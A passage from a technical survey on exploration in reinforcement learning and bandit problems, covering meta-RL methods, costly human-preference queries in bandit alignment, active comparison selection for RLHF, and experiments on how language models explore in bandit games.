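An untrained agent does not know how to use what it finds. Suppose it discovers the mean of one unknown arm. If it then always chose the better of that arm and the safe one, it would earn 0.70 per pull on average. If it chose among all ten arms at random, it would earn 0.05. To beat the safe arm's 0.5, it must use its discovery correctly in about 70 per cent of its later pulls. Until it can, exploring lowers its total reward, so training reduces exploration. Once the agent stops exploring, it makes no discoveries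 and so never learns to use them.

Norman and Clune did five training runs on this bandit with RL², a standard method that maximises the total reward over all pulls. In four runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. In the fifth, it earned about 80. When the researchers lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² earned 118 on average, although this version offers less reward. This comparison is their clearest evidence, because only the safe arm's reward changes.

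Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn as much as possible in a single episode, given what the explore policy has found. The explore policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before, and its own reward does not count. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes to spend on exploring before the agent switches to exploiting for good. They compared it with RL² and two other methods that maximise total reward:

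| Problem | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure room, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The hand-designed rules UCB1 and Thompson sampling did well on the bandit whose safe arm paid 0.5, earning 116.8 and 123.3 respectively. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both did badly even when the safe arm paid 0.

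In the treasure rooms, the agent moves on a grid with eight objects it cannot see. When their values range from −4 to 2, an unknown object gives an average reward of −1. Only a third of the objects are worth returning to, and these give an average reward of 1 per visit. Finding an object therefore increases total reward only if the agent makes good use of it in more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In the maze, where the agent has to find goals that usually carry a penalty, they learned to turn on the spot. The best possible average in the maze is at most 0.64.

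RL² and VariBAD stopped improving in the treasure room almost at once, and so did HyperX, even when the researchers trained it for ten times as long. But First-Explore also beat the other methods where exploring did not require giving up reward, so part of its advantage must come from other differences in training. Its explore policy also ignores its own reward, so penalties do not prevent harmful experiments. Norman and Clune give the example of a kitchen robot that endangers people while trying out a recipe, and suggest adding a safety penalty.

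### Exploration from a purely exploitative objective

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They hypothesised that an agent will explore without an exploration bonus if problems recur, the agent can remember earlier results, and training credits actions for rewards that come much later.

They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters to predict the value of each action and then to choose the action with the highest prediction. In their bandit, the agent chose among three arms whose rewards stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average, before a new problem began. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1, the results were as follows:

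| Average episodes per problem | Trained model | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Thompson sampling is not designed for such short runs, which makes the model's advantage over it less surprising. The model's performance also depended on its memory. It still scored 0.55 with a memory of 64 tokens, but did no better than chance with 32. In a grid world, it scored 0.67 with 1,024 tokens and 0.12 with 256. Its exploration there was unreliable. In some trials it never found the goal, and in others it kept walking into walls.

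In these experiments, a reward one episode ahead counted 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, so the objective that Rentschler and Roberts call greedy also rewarded planning ahead. They tested a fully greedy agent by setting this discount factor to 0, so that training rewarded only the current episode. The score fell to 0.41 in the grid world, but in the bandit the model kept exploring and did about as well as before.

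They attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. The model's predictions vary with irrelevant details of its memory, so choosing the highest prediction may resemble choosing the highest random draw. In support, they found that the model's choices varied at first and became more consistent as results accumulated. They acknowledge that no theory yet establishes this mechanism. Some of the behaviour may not need this mechanism. If all arms come from the same distribution, a greedy agent with accurate beliefs abandons an arm that fails at first, because an untried arm now looks better.

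The two papers are compatible, because they differ in where the training data came from and in how much reward the learner lost by exploring. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of actions chosen uniformly at random, without regard to reward, so the data covered every arm however little the model itself would have explored. RL² had to learn from its own choices, so when it stopped exploring, it also stopped getting the data that could have changed its policy. The three-armed bandit also had no safe arm to make early exploration look like a mistake. Training the Llama model on Norman and Clune's bandit, once with random data and once with data from its own choices, would show which difference matters more.

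## Bandit models in which human preferences must be asked for

In the models so far, the agent sees the reward each time it pulls an arm. But if the reward is meant to measure what people want, someone has to tell the agent what they want, which takes time and money. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) includes this in a *bandit alignment problem*, where the agent sees the outcome of each action but not how much a person values it. The agent can ask the person, but each question reduces its reward.

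Regret here measures the loss by the person's own preferences, unlike in the earlier painkiller example, so low regret means that the agent does what the person wants. The signal could still be badly chosen, though, because the person's answers are only assumed to reflect their preferences.

### The model

The agent has a set of environment actions $\mathcal{A}_e$ and a set of questions $\mathcal{A}_h$. In each round it picks one action from either set and gets an observation $o$:

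- An environment action $a$ produces $o$ with probability $\rho_\phi(o \mid a)$, where $\phi$ stands for unknown facts about the environment.
- A question $a$ produces the answer $o$ with probability $\rho_\theta(o \mid a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's unknown preferences.
- The reward is $\mathcal{R}(a, o, \theta)$. The agent never sees it and cannot work it out from $o$, because it depends on $\theta$. For questions, the reward is negative.

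An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the reward depends only on the action and the observation. The agent then knows its reward after every pull, so it does not need to ask about human preferences.

Jeon and Van Roy analyse one simple version. Arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 from this arm at $\theta_a$ and outcome 0 at $1-\theta_a$, so the arm's mean reward is

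$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

Asking about arm $a$ costs 1 and gets the answer 1 with probability $\theta_a$. The agent starts with a uniform prior on every $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$. If an arm produces outcome 1 in 90 per cent of pulls, it is worth 0.82 to a person with $\theta_a = 0.9$ and 0.18 to a person with $\theta_a = 0.1$. The agent can't tell these two people apart by pulling the arm, no matter how often.

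### Why some agents never ask

A question has a reward of −1 under every hypothesis, while an arm's mean reward is never below 0, so a question is never the best action. Thompson sampling picks only actions that might be the best, so it never asks a question. UCB methods don't either, because even an optimistic estimate of a question's reward is −1. For the same reason, both methods avoid the "cheating" actions described earlier, but in this problem they can learn about preferences only by asking questions.

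Without answers, the expected value of $\theta_a$ stays at 1/2, and so does every arm's expected reward, whatever the agent learns about outcomes. In a problem with 16 arms, the best one has a mean of about 0.80 on average. An agent that never asks therefore loses about 0.30 per round forever. (Jeon and Van Roy say that Thompson sampling picks arms uniformly at random here, which is exact only for two arms. With more arms, it favours those with predictable outcomes, since they could be very good. They could equally be very bad, so regret is linear in any case.)

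Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) had already made this point in *Active Reinforcement Learning* about a simpler problem, in which the agent can give up some reward to see the reward of the arm it pulls. Doing this always makes the current round worse, so the agent cannot use optimism or Thompson sampling to decide when to do it.

### When asking pays

Suppose that an assistant can write short or long answers. It knows that a user values one kind at 0.7 and the other at 0.5, but not which is which. A question costs 1 and takes up a round. If both hypotheses are equally likely, the assistant earns an average of 0.6 per round without asking. If it asks and the user's reply is always right, it earns 0.7 in every later round. With $T$ rounds left, asking pays if

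$$-1 + 0.7\,(T-1) > 0.6\,T,$$

which holds when at least 18 rounds remain. The result depends on how sure the assistant already is and how reliable the reply is:

| Prior for the two hypotheses | Reply is right | Reward per round without asking | Reward per round after one reply | One question pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Always | 0.60 | 0.70 | 18 rounds |
| 50/50 | 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.66 | 28 rounds |
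| 90/10 | Always | 0.68 | 0.70 | 86 rounds |
| 90/10 | 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | Never |

In the last row, a reply that contradicts the assistant's belief lowers its confidence only from 90 to 69 per cent, so it would write the same kind of answer whatever the user said. An agent that values each question by itself would therefore never ask. But two contradicting replies would lower the assistant's confidence to 36 per cent and change its choice. A plan to ask once, and a second time only if the first reply contradicts its belief, is worthwhile if there are at least 379 rounds. Plans that allow further questions are worthwhile with fewer rounds.

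Krueger and colleagues warn that such an agent stops asking too early. Their rule estimates how many queries it would take to change the agent's choice, and makes another query only if their total cost is below a set multiple of the loss expected from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did reasonably well at both costs. Methods that ignored the query cost sometimes did badly.

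They also note that an agent should not ask for information about something it can't avoid. A chess program passes through the starting position in every game, so learning the value of that position would not change any of its moves.

### The information ratio

Computing the best plan for asking is usually too hard, so Jeon and Van Roy use *information-directed sampling*, which Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, introduced for bandits. In each round, the agent chooses action probabilities $\pi$ that minimise the *information ratio*,

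$$\Gamma_t(\pi) = \frac{\big(\text{expected regret in this round}\big)^2}{\text{expected information gained in this round}}.$$

The information gained is the mutual information between the unknowns, $\theta$ and $\phi$, and the agent's next observation. This is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about them. A question can therefore be worth asking even if it is not the best action under any hypothesis.

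Take the assistant with 50/50 beliefs and a reliable user. Writing an answer has an expected regret of 0.1 and provides no information. Asking has a regret of 1.7 and provides one bit, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in natural units. If the assistant asks with probability $x$, the ratio is

$$\frac{(0.1 + 1.6x)^2}{0.69\,x},$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.1/1.6 = 1/16$. The assistant asks in one round out of 16 on average until it gets its reply. Without the square in the numerator, the ratio would be lowest at $x = 1$, and the agent would keep paying for information as long as there was anything to learn.

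By the same calculation, an agent with 90/10 beliefs asks a question roughly once every 84 rounds. This holds even if the reply is right only 80 per cent of the time, because a reply that can't yet change the agent's choice still reduces its uncertainty.

Information-directed sampling doesn't depend on the number of rounds left. With a thousand rounds left, the assistant with 50/50 beliefs should ask at once and lose 1.7, but under this rule it waits and loses about 3.2 on average. With five rounds left, it should not ask at all, but under the rule it asks with a probability of 28 per cent.

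### Regret of the methods compared

Jeon and Van Roy prove the following for their version of the problem:

| Method | When it asks | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Asking at a fixed rate | Forever, at the same rate | Linear |
| Explore, then exploit | Only during a first phase of fixed length | Linear |
| Thompson sampling | Never | Linear |
| Information-directed sampling | With a probability that depends on expected regret and information | At most of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms |

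The paper concludes that an agent has to explore infinitely often and in a reward-sensitive way. Its simulations used 16 arms and averaged results over ten random problems. The explore-then-exploit agents first sampled each of the 16 arms and 16 questions either 100 or 500 times, which took 3,200 or 16,000 rounds. These agents' regret kept growing linearly after that phase, while the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

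Much of the difference in these simulations comes from reward lost in the first phase. An agent that uses half its rounds to ask questions loses about 1.05 units of reward per round, or about 17,000 over the longer phase. Losses are much smaller afterwards. With 100 samples of each arm, the typical error in a good arm's estimated value is about 0.035, so an agent that picks the wrong arm usually picks one nearly as good as the best.

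The guarantee for information-directed sampling is also weak. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ counting both arms and questions, it is

$$R_T \leq \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal{A}|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

With 16 arms, the bound is about 250,000 after 10,000 rounds, although no agent could lose more than 20,000 in that time. The bound stays above the loss from never asking until about four trillion rounds have passed.

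The proof bounds the information ratio of an agent that picks an arm by Thompson sampling and then, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, asks about that arm instead of pulling it. Information-directed sampling has the lowest ratio in every round, so the bound applies to it too. But the first agent has the same guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that information-directed sampling is better than Thompson sampling with occasional questions, as long as the designer can match $\varepsilon$ to the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the proof uses an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.6 per cent. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $(|\mathcal{A}|/T)^{1/3}$ in the same inequality improves the bound from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$.

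Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is $\sqrt{T}$, as in their simulations. This may seem to conflict with Krueger and colleagues, who point out that the worst-case regret of a bandit with paid observations grows like $T^{2/3}$. The difference is that Jeon and Van Roy average over uniform priors, under which near-ties between the best arms are rare. After $m$ questions about each arm, the estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The agent then picks the wrong arm only if the top two are about that close, which has a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and loses about $1/\sqrt{m}$ per round if it does. Up to constants, total regret is therefore

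$$m + \frac{T}{m},$$

which is lowest at $m = \sqrt{T}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{T}$. In the worst case the top arms are always that close, so the second term is $T/\sqrt{m}$ and the lowest total is of order $T^{2/3}$. This rough calculation supports the conjecture. It also suggests that an explore-then-exploit agent would do as well if its first phase grew like $\sqrt{T}$. Jeon and Van Roy's negative result covers only phases of fixed length.

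### Which question to ask

The ratio in the bandit alignment problem counts information about every preference. All questions carry the same penalty, so the agent asks the one it expects to learn most from, usually one about the arm it has asked about least. Reward therefore affects how often the agent asks but hardly affects which arms it asks about, and it will keep asking about arms that it already knows to be bad.

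Russo and Van Roy's original ratio counts only information about which action is best. In their example, a shop can display any selection of products to a customer, who then picks a favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about which selection to display. But an agent with a large enough bonus for information about all the customer's preferences would hide the favourite to find out which product comes second.

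Jeon and Van Roy's problem is a variant of the *hidden utility bandit*, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) describe in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. In that model, the agent can choose among several teachers, each with a known price and a known rationality $\beta$. A teacher prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta\,U(i)}}{e^{\beta\,U(i)} + e^{\beta\,U(j)}},$$

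where $U$ is the items' hidden utility. A less reliable teacher can be more informative. If $\beta$ is very high, the teacher always picks the better item, which reveals the order but not the size of the difference. With $\beta = 0.3$, the teacher picks the better item 57 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 1 and 71 per cent if they differ by 3, so repeated answers reveal the size too.

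Their agent treats asking as part of a planning problem and solves it approximately by simulating possible futures. They tested it on 20 tasks in which a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. It earned more discounted reward than agents that asked only during a fixed first phase, and it learned the papers' relevance more accurately. But the comparison favoured their agent, because the others had to use a professor with $\beta = 0.01$, who in the study's example prefers the most relevant kind of paper to the least relevant only 52 per cent of the time.

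In a second experiment, the arms were COVID-19 vaccines and the "teachers" were medical tests. An agent that vaccinated at random and never used a test earned slightly more reward on average than the planner, although it never found out which vaccine was best. Within a single trial, using the tests reduced reward by more than their results increased it.

### Honest answers, known costs and correct priors

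The bandit alignment problem assumes that the person's answers are independent draws whose probabilities match their true preferences. It also assumes that the person never gets tired, changes their mind or answers strategically, and that the agent can't influence what they say. If these assumptions fail, asking more questions doesn't help. For example, an arm might produce outcome 1 in 90 per cent of pulls, and the person might value this outcome at 0.4 but politely answer as if they valued it at 0.6. The arm is worth 0.42, but the agent's estimate approaches 0.58. An agent in an ordinary bandit would correct this overestimate by pulling the arm, but this agent never can, because it doesn't see the arm's rewards.

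Strategic answers can do more damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses an existing method that combines several people's preferences. In the worst case, one person who answers strategically can make the learned policy almost worthless to the group as a whole, even when data is plentiful and a very good policy exists.

Other work relaxes some of the remaining assumptions. Freedman and colleagues let the penalty for asking differ between teachers and show how to estimate each teacher's reliability from data, but they assume that all teachers share the same underlying preferences. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent incurs a penalty of 0.2 whenever it asks to see its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also considers agents that incur the penalty but see nothing. Its method still learned the observable rewards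 when requests succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, and when some rewards were never visible.

The regret bound for the bandit alignment problem is an average over the agent's prior, so it gives no guarantee if that prior is wrong. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) removes the need for a correct prior in a related class of problems, where rewards and observations are both linear in the unknowns. It proves that a version of information-directed sampling has nearly the best possible worst-case regret when there are finitely many actions. The agent still has to know how its observations relate to reward, and if the observations don't determine which action is best, every agent has linear regret in the worst case. The theorem doesn't directly cover Jeon and Van Roy's problem, because the reward there contains the product of two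 unknowns, $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$.

### Choosing comparisons when training language models

Researchers studying *active exploration* try to learn more from each comparison that people make in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) choose policies by expected reward plus a bonus for expected information, and prove that regret averaged over the prior grows like $\sqrt{T}$. In their model, the agent receives a comparison after every episode with no penalty. Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret under these conditions, because the agent gets information about preferences whatever it does.

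In the largest experiment, reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A reward model with 100 slightly different versions of its final layers then predicts, for every pair, how likely a person is to prefer the first response. The system asks about the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half of the versions predict 90 per cent and half predict 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16, and an answer would show which half is wrong. If all versions predict 50 per cent, the variance is 0, because they all give the two responses an equal chance. For one prompt, which asked for the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

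With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model as answers arrived, which also helped without the new way of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this figure extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond their data. The human answers were simulated by another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same simulator judged the final model, so the result shows how efficiently the method learns the simulator's preferences. The system also asks one question per prompt, so it never decides whether a question is worth asking.

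*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a family of methods that add an exploration bonus to the training objective. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that explores randomly but chooses which comparisons to ask for. The method also updates its policy less often to reduce the annotators' work. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a limit on the number of answers needed for a problem of a given difficulty, but leaves open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it.

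## Experiments with language models as bandit players

A language model can play a bandit game without further training. An experimenter describes the arms in a prompt, lists the choices and rewards so far, and asks for the next choice. After pulling that arm, the experimenter adds the result to the list and asks again. The model's weights stay the same during the game, so it can adapt only through the prompt.

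None of the proofs applies directly to a language model, because nobody knows in advance what rule its choices follow. Experimenters usually prompt the model to maximise total reward, but its training may have left it with tendencies that don't serve this goal. They therefore compare its choices with those of agents whose rules are known, such as UCB and greedy agents.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, describe an example with five coloured buttons. Green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and the player has not yet pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red, while UCB presses yellow because it is the only untried arm.

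### Measures of exploration in a short game

Regret in a short game says little about how a player explores, since a greedy player that starts with a good arm also has low regret. Researchers therefore use some additional measures:

- The *share of greedy choices* is the share of rounds in which the player picks the arm with the highest average so far. *Exploitation rate* is the term in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025).
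- The *share of arms tried* counts the arms that the player has pulled at least once.
- A *suffix failure* at round $t$ means that the player never picks the best arm from round $t$ to the end of the game.

A suffix failure looks like lock-in, but a finite game can't prove that the player would never have returned to the best arm. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its models with a version of UCB that adds a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n(a)}$ to each arm's average. Suppose that this agent has pulled the best arm once and got a reward 1.5 below the leading arm's average. In round 300 the best arm's bonus is only about 1.2, so the agent has not yet retried it. The agent will do so after about 10,000 rounds, but in a 300-round game it looks the same as one that would never retry it.

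Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly in games of 100 rounds. Under most prompts, a large share of runs almost never chose the best arm, a few chose it nearly always, and there were many suffix failures. Three GPT-4 set-ups avoided suffix failures, but two of them kept spreading their choices across all the arms and so made little use of the rewards they had seen. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino write in *DORA Explorer* (2026) that only one of the 2024 study's 32 prompt designs led to reliable exploration. In that design, GPT-4 reasoned step by step about a summary of past results prepared by the experimenters' software.

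### Correct reasoning and greedy choices

Schmied and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using games with 5, 10 or 20 arms that lasted 50 rounds. They describe three failures: greediness, frequency bias and a gap between "knowing" and "doing".

Greediness, or settling on an arm too early, was the most widespread failure. In ten-armed games, when the models reasoned in writing before each choice, the smallest tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25 per cent. The models tried hardly any new arms after the tenth round. In twenty-armed games, the largest models tried 45 per cent of the arms. If the best arm was as likely as any other to go untried, the larger models never tried it in about a third of the ten-armed games with written reasoning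 and more than half of the twenty-armed games.

Frequency bias is a tendency to repeat whichever arm appears most often in the prompt, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that repeated one arm up to 100 times. The smallest model picked the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time, and the largest 14 per cent. The largest model showed little of this bias but was still greedy.

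To test for the third failure, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's index and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest index to the right arm, which it did in 87 per cent of cases. But even when its reasoning was correct, the model usually made a greedy choice. According to the paper's results section, it chose greedily in 58 per cent of these cases and followed the algorithm in 21 per cent. The greedy share is 64 per cent in the paper's introduction.

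In these figures, "greedy" means choosing the arm with the highest index among those the model has already tried. Once the model has tried every arm, this is also the arm that UCB recommends, and Schmied and colleagues count choosing it as optimal. They therefore label a choice greedy only when the model passed over an untried arm. The gap between reasoning and action is thus mostly a failure to try new arms, and it gives little evidence about whether the model retries arms whose early rewards were low by chance.

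A simple intervention supports this reading. Schmied and colleagues made the models try every arm once at the start, which improved performance more than any other method they tested and brought the largest model close to UCB. The models could apparently use evidence about all the arms but did not collect it themselves.

### How training changes play

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on the rewards from many bandit games, reinforcing the written reasoning that led to higher rewards. The weights changed during this training, but not during the games used for testing. Regret fell for both models. The share of arms that the smallest model tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level. After training, it chose the most frequent arm 35 per cent of the time in histories with at most ten repetitions, down from 70 per cent, but frequency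 bias remained strong when the history contained many repetitions.

The model still explored less effectively than UCB. The arms' own rewards had not taught it to explore enough, so the designers had to reward exploration directly. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model chose an untried arm raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and lowered regret further. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched the untrained model that used it.

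Chen and colleagues examined more closely what training teaches. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games with five arms and 50 rounds, and tested them on games of up to 300 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations. Others learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the pulled arm's payment, on its true mean, or on whether the choice matched UCB's. The results for the larger model were as follows:

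| Player | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best arm chosen | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on the arms' payments | 1.01 | 91.7% | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on the arms' true means | 1.01 | 95.8% | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 85.7% | 9.4% |
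| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy agent | 1.01 | 98.3% | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training raised rewards and lowered regret, but the trained models abandoned the best arm more often. The untrained model had no suffix failures (games in which an agent permanently stops choosing the best arm) because it never settled on one arm, which lowered its reward in every game. The greedy agent earned as much as two of the trained models, although it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its games. Average reward over 300 rounds therefore can't show whether a model has learned to explore.

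These percentages come from only 64 games per player. The model rewarded for matching UCB had six suffix failures and UCB itself had three, so this difference could easily be chance. The formula in the model's written reasoning is better evidence of a lasting problem. In 98 per cent of cases, the model that learned to match UCB wrote down a bonus of the form

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}.$$

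UCB's bonus has $\ln t$ in place of $\ln(n(a)+1)$, so it grows while the agent neglects an arm. The model's bonus stays the same until the model pulls the arm again, so it may never pull an arm again after one bad result. When trained on games with rewards of 0 or 1, the model settled on $C/\sqrt{n(a)}$. This is the fixed optimism, with $\eta = C^2$, that Banihashem and colleagues proved to cause linear regret. The model made frequent arithmetic errors, and when its choice departed from its formula, the choice was greedy more than 86 per cent of the time.

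Chen and colleagues attribute this to how UCB changes during a game. As its exploration bonuses shrink, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average reward, so a model can get most of the reward for imitating UCB by picking that arm too. The few rounds in which UCB explores have little influence on training.

The trained models kept their lower regret in games six times as long and in games with other kinds of reward, though some training methods transferred better than others. The model rewarded for matching UCB transferred most reliably. Models trained on the game's own rewards did worse in their bad runs on unfamiliar games. The version that learned from worked examples with rewards of 0 or 1 often miscalculated when rewards were negative, and then ignored its own results. Another version trained on worked examples suddenly made more errors in round 51, just past the length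 of its training games. The 3-billion-parameter model learned from UCB but didn't improve when trained on the arms' true means.

### Arm names and negative rewards

A bandit algorithm ignores the names of its arms. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested whether language models also ignore them. Their games had three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some arms had random strings as names, and others had names that suggested a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, they swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

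The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task with no noise. Scores range from 0, if the player always chose the best arm, to 1, if it always chose the worst. Choosing at random would score 0.5 on average, and the algorithm UCB1 scored 0.15.

| Arm names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranking words, correct | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
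| Ranking words, swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions of clothes, correct | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Descriptions of clothes, swapped | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Informative names reduced exploration. This helped when the names matched the rewards, because the model could skip the bad arms. When they didn't match, the models often did much worse than random choice, even though pulling each arm once would have exposed the mismatch. OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of every run. The belief that names rank the arms is a decoy here. A model that pulls "Highest" and gets 25 has seen nothing to contradict that belief, because it doesn't know that another arm pays 75.

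Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every arm's average reward, which gave −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the gaps between the arms or the best strategy, but the models explored much more. In a separate test, the experimenters forced the first choice, set its reward between −2 and 2, and checked whether the model switched arms. OLMo and Qwen3 switched far more often after negative rewards. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task with descriptive names.

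Austin and colleagues think the models expect rewards on a certain scale because of their training texts. The behaviour resembles that of a greedy agent that estimates the value of untried arms as 0. Such an agent tries another arm after a reward of −1 and stays with the same arm after a reward of 1. This estimate would be sensible if rewards were usually spread around zero, but it means that a designer can change how much a model explores by shifting all the rewards up or down.

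The models explored slightly more when warned that names might mislead them, and much more when the prompt added an instruction to explore. Both changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied widely. Each condition had only ten runs, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the exact figures.

### More exploration without training

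A natural way to make a model explore is to raise its *temperature*, a setting that makes its choice of each token more random. Gurjar and colleagues point out that more random wording does not necessarily lead to different actions. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on 20 bandit games of 500 rounds each. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, it had suffix failures in 90 per cent of runs and chose the best arm in 10 per cent of rounds. At 1.5, it had no suffix failures and chose the best arm in 67.5 per cent of rounds, but it did not keep to that arm consistently and gave more invalid answers.

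Their method, DORA Explorer, adds randomness to the choice between whole actions. For a bandit game, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a list of several possible actions.
2. The method scores each action by how probable the model finds its words, with a penalty if some words are much less probable than others.
3. It picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 over the game.

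Every action on the list is equally likely to be chosen at first, but by the end an action that scores 0.2 below the best is about 1/3,000 as likely to be chosen as the best one. This is Boltzmann exploration with the model's word probabilities in place of average rewards.

| Method | Regret after 500 rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
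| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 1.1% |

DORA removed nearly all of the excess regret over Thompson sampling, but a high temperature alone achieved most of this improvement. DORA's schedule also ignores the rewards and has to fit the length of the game, like an exploration phase of fixed length.

For less predictable tasks, another version lets the model choose when and how strongly to explore, and rules out actions the model has already taken in the same situation. In the text-based cooking game TextWorld, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 45.5 per cent with this version, compared with 31.4 per cent with a standard prompting method.

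### Evidence from newer models

The clearest evidence of greediness comes from models that are old or small by 2026 standards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used models from 2023 and earlier, and the training experiments used versions of Gemma2 and Qwen 2.5 with at most 9 billion parameters. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) reports that models with better language understanding and reasoning tend to explore better, so results from the older and smaller models may exaggerate how greedy current models are. In *Semantic Bandits*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 in most conditions.

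Longer reasoning seems to help models use evidence more than it helps them collect it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with four buttons, one of which shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and is then scored only on naming the different one. People were right in about 61 per cent of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best possible strategy is right in 67.8 per cent.

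Guiomar and colleagues split each player's errors into those due to poor sampling and those due to poor use of the samples. On average, extended reasoning reduced errors from poor use of the samples by 10.9 percentage points, but errors from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models used their samples at least as well as people did, but every model sampled worse than people.

In this game, a good player concentrates its samples on the button most likely to be different. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 sampled almost as if it had seen no evidence. These sampling errors are therefore not a sign of greediness, and are closer to the failure of the GPT-4 set-ups that spread their choices evenly.

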